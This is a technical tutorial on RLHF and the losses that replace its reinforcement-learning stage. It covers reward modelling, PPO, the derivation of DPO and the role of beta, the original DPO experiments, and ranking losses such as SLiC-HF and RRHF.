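# Losses that replace reinforcement learning in RLHF: how direct preference and ranking objectives work, and when they stop matching it

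## What does RLHF optimise, and why is it hard to differentiate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After pre-training, a language model predicts the next piece of text well, but that alone does not make it helpful or truthful. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known of a group of simpler methods that aim at the same result with an ordinary loss function and no reinforcement learning loop. To judge whether these methods achieve it, we first need to know what RLHF computes.

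A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, spell out how the word carries over: the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself.

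### The three stages

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train the pre-trained model to imitate those responses. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this stage used about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the later stages.

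Next comes the *reward model*, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Every pair has a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labels are noisy: two of the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. So the link between scores and labels has to be a matter of probability, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

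$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r$ is a hidden quality score, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula using the economics of choice. If a judge perceives each response's true score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, the judge prefers $y_w$ with exactly this probability.

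Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, then means making the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the labelled pairs. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Add 10 to the score of every response to some prompt and the loss does not move. InstructGPT's developers had to fix the zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This slack looks like a nuisance, but the derivation of DPO depends on it.

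The last stage is reinforcement learning proper. The developers now hold $r_\phi$ fixed and look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

This is the RLHF objective. The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the responses $y$ come from the policy in training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

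The standard reason for the KL penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of this pipeline on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and they add that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied. In one task, they asked labellers to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

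A given $\beta$ constrains the policy less predictably than the formula suggests. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hit a target distance. Not all systems optimise exactly this objective. The developers of the main InstructGPT models added a term that rewards high likelihood on pre-training text, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks.

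### Why the reward cannot simply flow backwards

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through every operation between the weights and the loss. This works for supervised fine-tuning because the response $y$ is a fixed string from a dataset and the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a smooth function of the weights. In the RLHF objective, the policy samples $y$ itself. A small change in the weights usually leaves a sampled token the same, and otherwise switches it to a different token, so there is no useful gradient through the sampled tokens from the reward model back to the policy.

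For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x, y)$. Every probability in it varies smoothly with $\theta$, so the sum has a gradient. It is therefore too strong, strictly, to say that the objective is not differentiable because language generation is discrete, as Rafailov and colleagues do. The sum is hard to differentiate because it has too many terms. LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{450}$ different responses of 100 tokens. No computer can add up that many terms, and the KL term is a sum over the same responses.

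What one can do is rewrite the gradient as an average over samples. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x, y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

To include the penalty, subtract it from the reward of each response:

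$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This $R$ depends on $\theta$ too, but the extra term in its gradient is a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. So the same formula holds with $R$ in place of $r_\phi$. Sample $m$ prompts, let the policy write a response to each, and average:

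$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x_i, y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is the basic policy-gradient estimator, known as REINFORCE. It backpropagates only through the log-probability of a response the policy has already generated, and it uses the reward model's score without needing its derivative.

The estimator is right on average, but any single estimate can be far from the true gradient. Suppose a policy chooses between a bad answer with reward 0 and a good answer with reward 1, and its only adjustable weight is the log-odds of the good answer. If the good answer has probability 0.2, the true gradient without the penalty is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. On average, four out of five samples are the bad answer and give an estimate of 0, while the fifth is the good answer and gives 0.8. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the sampled answer,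 from the reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, again because the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. With the expected reward of 0.2 as the baseline, the two estimates become 0.04 and 0.64, and the variance falls from about 0.10 to 0.06. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long and usually get a single score at the end, which makes it harder to tell which tokens contributed to the score.

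Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and video games, became the standard algorithm for this stage. It makes two changes to the plain estimator. A second trained network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come from each point in a response, and from its predictions PPO computes an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, roughly how much better a token turned out than expected. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. The plain estimator holds only at the weights that produced the samples, and repeated steps on one batch often led to destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time, and maximises the average of

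$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big),$$

where clipping confines the ratio to a band around 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The clip limits movement away from the last round's policy, whereas the KL penalty limits movement away from the reference, and RLHF uses both. The price is four networks in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function) and a training loop that must stop to generate text at every round. Some researchers doubt that language models need all this. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that gradients in this setting are not noisy enough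 to justify PPO's caution, and they describe two leaner algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, which drop the value function and compare each response with others to the same prompt.

Human labels are the other large expense. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the responses, and the rest of the pipeline can stay as it is. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI labels may replace or supplement human ones, chiefly in the preference data and the reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found the two sources of labels comparable on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also tried getting the reward directly from an off-the-shelf model during training, without training a reward model, and this outperformed their standard version of RLAIF. The formulas above still apply,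 but $r_\phi$ now estimates the labelling model's preferences, including any biases.

### Surrogate losses

A *surrogate loss*, as the term will be used from here on, is a loss that developers minimise in place of the RLHF objective and that is differentiable in the policy's weights. (Schulman and colleagues use "surrogate" for PPO's own clipped objective, which is a different thing.) The responses enter such a loss as given strings, exactly as in supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary backpropagation works. For a labelled pair, a common form is

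$$\ell\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a decreasing function and $s_\theta$ is a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. The difference between the two scores is the *margin*, and training widens it.

Two families of losses differ in how they score a response. *Policy-based* losses set $s_\theta(x, y)$ to $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This score follows from the known closed form of the best policy under the RLHF objective. DPO is the leading example. *Ranking-based* losses use the likelihood of the response, in the simplest case $s_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and push the better response's score above the worse one's. They come from learning-to-rank, a branch of machine learning that Chaudhari and colleagues name as another way to use preferences.

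Log-ratio and likelihood scores can differ even before training begins. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −50, perhaps because the chosen response is longer. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and so is the margin between them. Under the likelihood score the margin is −30, and the loss is large. If the two values were swapped, the likelihood score would give little or no loss at the start, whereas a log-ratio loss would still push the two responses apart. A log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which a likelihood alone does not, so with a ranking-based loss any limit on the policy's drift has to come from elsewhere in the training.

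Whether a method uses a surrogate loss is separate from where its responses come from. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses, and *online* training uses responses newly sampled from the current policy. PPO is online and DPO in its original form is offline, but a surrogate loss can also be trained on fresh samples. In SPIN, a self-play method that Zeng and colleagues describe, the current policy generates a new response in each round. The human demonstration counts as the chosen response and the new one as rejected, and the loss is a log-ratio loss with the previous round's policy as the reference. Zeng and colleagues also mention an online form of DPO.

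Collecting fresh labels is different from sampling fresh responses. Ziegler and colleagues call their data collection "online" when people keep labelling new samples during training, and "offline" when all the labels come from the original model's output. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection 71% of the time, but on the style tasks it made no real difference. PPO sampled fresh responses in both cases, so comparing it with DPO on a fixed dataset changes both the loss and the source of the responses, and we can't tell from the result which change made the difference.

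## How does DPO turn the RLHF objective into a classification loss?

PPO optimizes the RLHF objective by repeatedly sampling responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead use the objective's closed-form solution, which gives exactly one optimal policy for each reward function. They invert this relationship to write the reward in terms of the policy, then train the policy directly on the preference labels with the loss that would otherwise train the reward model.

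### The derivation in four steps

The first step is to find the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. For a fixed prompt $x$, let $\pi$ be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a network can represent it. We can drop $x$ from the notation and write $r(y)$ and $\pi(y)$. The objective is then the average of $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$.

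Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ puts everything under one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to one. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that. The sum is the *partition function*,

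$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the rescaled denominator is a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and by Gibbs' inequality it is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work, which goes back at least to a 2007 paper on robot control.

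The formula does not give anyone a model to run. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, the same hopeless sum that made the objective hard to differentiate. So the second step is to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The third step is to substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

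$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

The one quantity that nobody could compute is gone, and what remains is a probability for each label in terms of policies. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. With the prompt back in the notation, the score of a response is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This score is the *implicit reward*, written $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y)$. The DPO loss is

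$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ with the implicit reward in place of the network's score $r_\phi$. Both are binary classification losses. The classifier predicts which of two responses the labeller chose, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the labeller's actual choice. In DPO, unlike in reward modelling, the same network is both the classifier and the language model.

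In the original recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy and have people compare them. More often they reuse a public dataset whose responses came from some other model. If that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference policy on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Training generates no text and needs two networks, while PPO needs four. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, that the reference policy never changes, so computing its log-probabilities once, before training, can cut peak memory by about half.

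The derivation also works when labellers rank several responses, as InstructGPT's did. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and the partition function cancels there too.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, $Z = 2.793$, gives optimal probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

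The log-ratios of the optimal policy to the reference are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is below the true reward by the same amount, $\log Z = 1.027$, so the log-ratios rise by exactly 1 from each response to the next, as the rewards do.

DPO uses the labellers' preferences instead of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time, the third to the second 73% of the time, and the third to the first 88% of the time. To match these figures, a policy's log-ratios must rise by 1 from each response to the next. The optimal policy above is the only one that meets this condition and has probabilities that sum to one, so with enough labels, DPO would find it without a reward model.

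The second response's probability falls slightly, from 0.3 to 0.292, even though its reward is higher than the reference policy's average reward of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.027 here.

The table repeats the calculation for two other values of $\beta$.

| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | KL from reference |
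|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.03 | 0.08 |

### Which rewards a policy can stand for

Rafailov and colleagues argue that nothing is lost when $\log Z$ drops out. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. For three responses to the same prompt, rewards of 10, 11 and 12 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2. Equivalent rewards give the same probabilities for the preference labels. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both every response's weight and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. The label probabilities and the optimal policy therefore depend only on which equivalence class the reward belongs to.

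Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero and $\beta > 0$, then each equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof starts with any reward $r$ in the class and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the formula from the second step it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy. Another proposition shows that each class has only one such member, since shifting it would make the policy's probabilities sum to something other than one. In the example, that member is −1.027, −0.027, 0.973.

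The theorem describes what log-ratios can represent, and its "some policy" can be any distribution. It does not guarantee that a given network can represent that policy, or that training on a finite dataset will find it. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), when the network cannot represent the policy, DPO finds the nearest reward that the network's policies can express, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem for models that generate text token by token, using rewards defined on unfinished responses.

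Rafailov and colleagues also use $Z(x)$ to explain why PPO can be unstable. At the optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response. In the example it is $0 + 1.027$, $1 + 0.027$ and $2 - 0.973$, which is 1.027 each time. With that value, $\beta \log Z(x)$, as the baseline, a policy-gradient estimate at the optimum would be zero for any sampled response. DPO needs no baseline, but PPO has to approximate one with its value function, which can be hard to train, and a poor approximation leaves the gradient noisy.

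### The gradient and its weight

Write $u$ for the margin $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

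A descent step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong label. Every pair starts at 0.5, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Once the margin reaches 3 the weight is below 0.05, and the pair has almost stopped contributing. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of about 0.95. (An appendix to the paper prints the two terms inside the sigmoid the other way round, which would put the most weight on the pairs already ranked correctly. The version in the main text is right, and Lambert derives the same one.)

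The reference policy appears in this gradient only through the weight, so replacing the weight with a constant makes the update the same for any reference. The result is unlikelihood training, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ without limit, because the loss keeps falling as long as the rejected response gets less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on Reddit summaries, and the two outputs they print begin with a few relevant words and then repeat "when" dozens of times. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless. Two samples are thin evidence of how often outputs degenerate like this, but the form of the loss is a good reason to expect it.

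### What β does without sampling

In RLHF, $\beta$ multiplies a penalty that the training loop measures on the policy's own samples. DPO draws no samples and never computes a KL divergence. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the constraint as implicit, present only because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears in the loss. What $\beta$ fixes there is an exchange rate between preference probabilities and log-ratios. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the margin is $\beta\Delta$. If a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer $y_w$, the loss on that pair is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$, or

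$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.73$ the logarithm is about 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, $\Delta$ is 2, and the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 7 times their value under the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, their default, $\Delta$ is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a formula for the whole policy with the same exponent, $1/\beta$. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data, the ideal minimiser is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, (\pi_w / \pi_l)^{1/\beta}$.

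So a large $\beta$ should keep the policy near the reference, and a small one should let it move further away. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO's minimiser approaches the reference policy as $\beta$ grows without bound, and puts all its probability on the single best response as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. They tested the second case on a toy problem with three responses, and the trained policy collapsed onto one of them at $\beta = 10^{-5}$.

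Their proof requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and many datasets fail that condition. If each pair has a single label, the empirical probability is $p = 1$, and the formula gives an infinite $\Delta$ for every $\beta$. The exact minimiser then does not depend on the reference policy. Real DPO models still resemble their reference, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints in training, such as early stopping and weight decay.

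Lambert calls DPO's final KL distance "static" because the dataset and $\beta$ determine the solution, and training moves directly towards it. Online reinforcement learning instead applies a penalty to each fresh sample and can adjust the penalty during training. Lambert's description is fair for the minimiser of the DPO loss, but where a real DPO run stops also depends on the optimiser, and $\beta$ also affects this by scaling the gradient.

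Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured this second role. He trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, at a fixed learning rate with plain gradient descent, over a range of values of $\beta$ and with five random seeds for most of them. The size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. The final KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 for $\beta = 0.002$ and was only 0.54 for $\beta = 0.01$, as the usual reading predicts. Below the peak the pattern reversed, and at the smallest values the policy hardly left the reference. Kruzhilov explains the shape with a stopping threshold $\tau$, the gradient size below which updates on a pair no longer matter. Setting $\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives

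$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big),$$

which is zero at $\beta = 2\tau$, peaks near $4.6\tau$ and then declines. In his runs $\tau$ was about 0.0006. Those values of $\beta$ are far below the usual 0.1, and the adaptive optimisers that most developers use partly hide the effect, so the usual reading is probably safe at ordinary settings.

The double role may explain why published accounts of $\beta$ contradict each other. *SP^2DPO* (2026) states that larger values produce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference, the opposite of Lambert's account. The *SP^2DPO* account is correct for the first steps of training, or for very small $\beta$, but backwards for the minimiser.

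Kruzhilov also warns against comparing loss values between runs with different $\beta$. The loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$ and starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ in every run. With $\beta = 0.002$, a pair whose $\Delta$ has reached 50 still has a loss of 0.644. That $\Delta$ is an enormous change in the odds, but someone watching the loss curve could easily conclude that the model had barely learned.

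### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the first few tokens of a film review with positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both halves of the RLHF objective. They fine-tuned the model on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. Then they made 22 training runs across DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They varied how conservative each method was, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and a target KL from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference.

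DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, which is more informative because this PPO had no reward-model error. Both methods had the same objective, so the gap must come from how well PPO optimised it in these runs. The labels were unusually clean, though, because the continuation the classifier scored higher was always labelled as preferred, with none of the disagreement found among human labellers.

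The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preference labels from an earlier study. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of $N$ responses from the fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues got these DPO results with little tuning of $\beta$.

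The same two policies then summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO still did better even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. Both policies lost to the human summaries far more often than they had on Reddit.

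Since GPT-4 was the judge, Rafailov and colleagues checked it against people. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of comparisons. On the same match-up, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked to favour concise summaries. The paper's main results use the second wording, which tracked the human judges more closely. GPT-4 agreed with individual people 67% to 70% of the time, at least as often as people agreed with each other (65%). The human comparison is still better evidence that DPO was ahead, because the change of wording moved GPT-4's result by 7 points, more than DPO's 4-point lead on Reddit summaries.

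The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO performed about as well as this stand-in or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's own chosen responses, again as judged by GPT-4. This is a good result for DPO, but it is little evidence of how a working PPO model would have performed.

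The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They reported needing almost no tuning, but other groups found DPO harder to use. According to Lambert, people didn't work out which data and settings made it work until about the autumn of 2023, some months after the paper came out. With later comparisons available, he judges that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

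## How do losses that rank answers by their likelihood work?

Ranking-based losses score a response by its likelihood, so most of them, unlike DPO, don't need a reference policy. The first ones appeared in 2023, around the same time as DPO.

### Total or average likelihood

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Suppose the policy gives a 20-token response a log-probability of −30 and a 40-token response a log-probability of −50. The shorter response ranks higher by total, but the longer one ranks higher by average per token, with −1.25 against −1.5.

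Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ is called length normalisation. The normalised score is

$$a_\theta(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If labellers prefer the 40-token response, the pair is already in the right order for a loss on the average, but badly out of order for a loss on the total. To correct the order under the total by changing only the chosen response, the policy would have to raise that response's typical token probability from 0.29 to 0.47. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that this pressure inflates the probability of long sequences in general and can make the text degenerate.

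### SLiC-HF: a hinge on each pair

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the total. Their method, sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge loss. Until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, every step pushes the two apart with the same strength. The push then stops, whereas DPO's weight decreases gradually. With $\delta = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the push stops when the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

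The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target response, meant to keep the policy near the supervised model. The target can be a human-written response or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference. A KL penalty performed about as well in earlier work on the same method, but it requires a second copy of the weights.

The pairs can come straight from a human preference dataset, in which case the loss needs no reward model. Alternatively, the supervised model generates eight responses per prompt and a separate model ranks them. Zhao and colleagues tested a reward model that scores each response alone and a ranking model that compares two responses. The ranking model matched held-out human labels slightly more often, 73% against 71%.

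The SLiC-HF paper tested these methods on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, and measured how often the ranking model scored the T5 model's summaries above human-written ones. The supervised model's summaries scored higher 45% of the time. Further supervised training on the best of eight samples raised this to 65%, and SLiC-HF on ranked samples reached 86%. Learning from the rejected responses evidently helps a lot, but the absolute figures are inflated because the same ranking model picked the training pairs and graded the results.

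Training directly on the human pairs reached 83%. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose a checkpoint. This version therefore still depended on a learned model, even though it trained without a reward model.

Human judges then compared SLiC-HF with a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from an earlier study. They preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when the ranking model had ordered its samples. When the reward model had ordered them, they preferred it 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant. These are good results for a much smaller policy, but the ranking model had 11 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for PPO's reward model. The SLiC-HF summaries were also a little longer, and at matched lengths the two methods performed about equally well.

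### RRHF: several scored responses at once

RRHF, short for "rank responses to align human feedback", takes $k$ responses to each prompt from any source: the model itself, other models or people. Each response $y_i$ comes with a score $r_i$. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, minimise

$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; a_\theta(x, y_i) - a_\theta(x, y_j)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

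The ranking term is a hinge loss without a margin, applied to the average likelihood, so a pair stops contributing as soon as it is in the right order, however narrowly. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because the method worked without one and tuning it takes time. The last term trains the policy on the highest-scoring response. Giving the ranking term 10 or 100 times the weight made the results worse.

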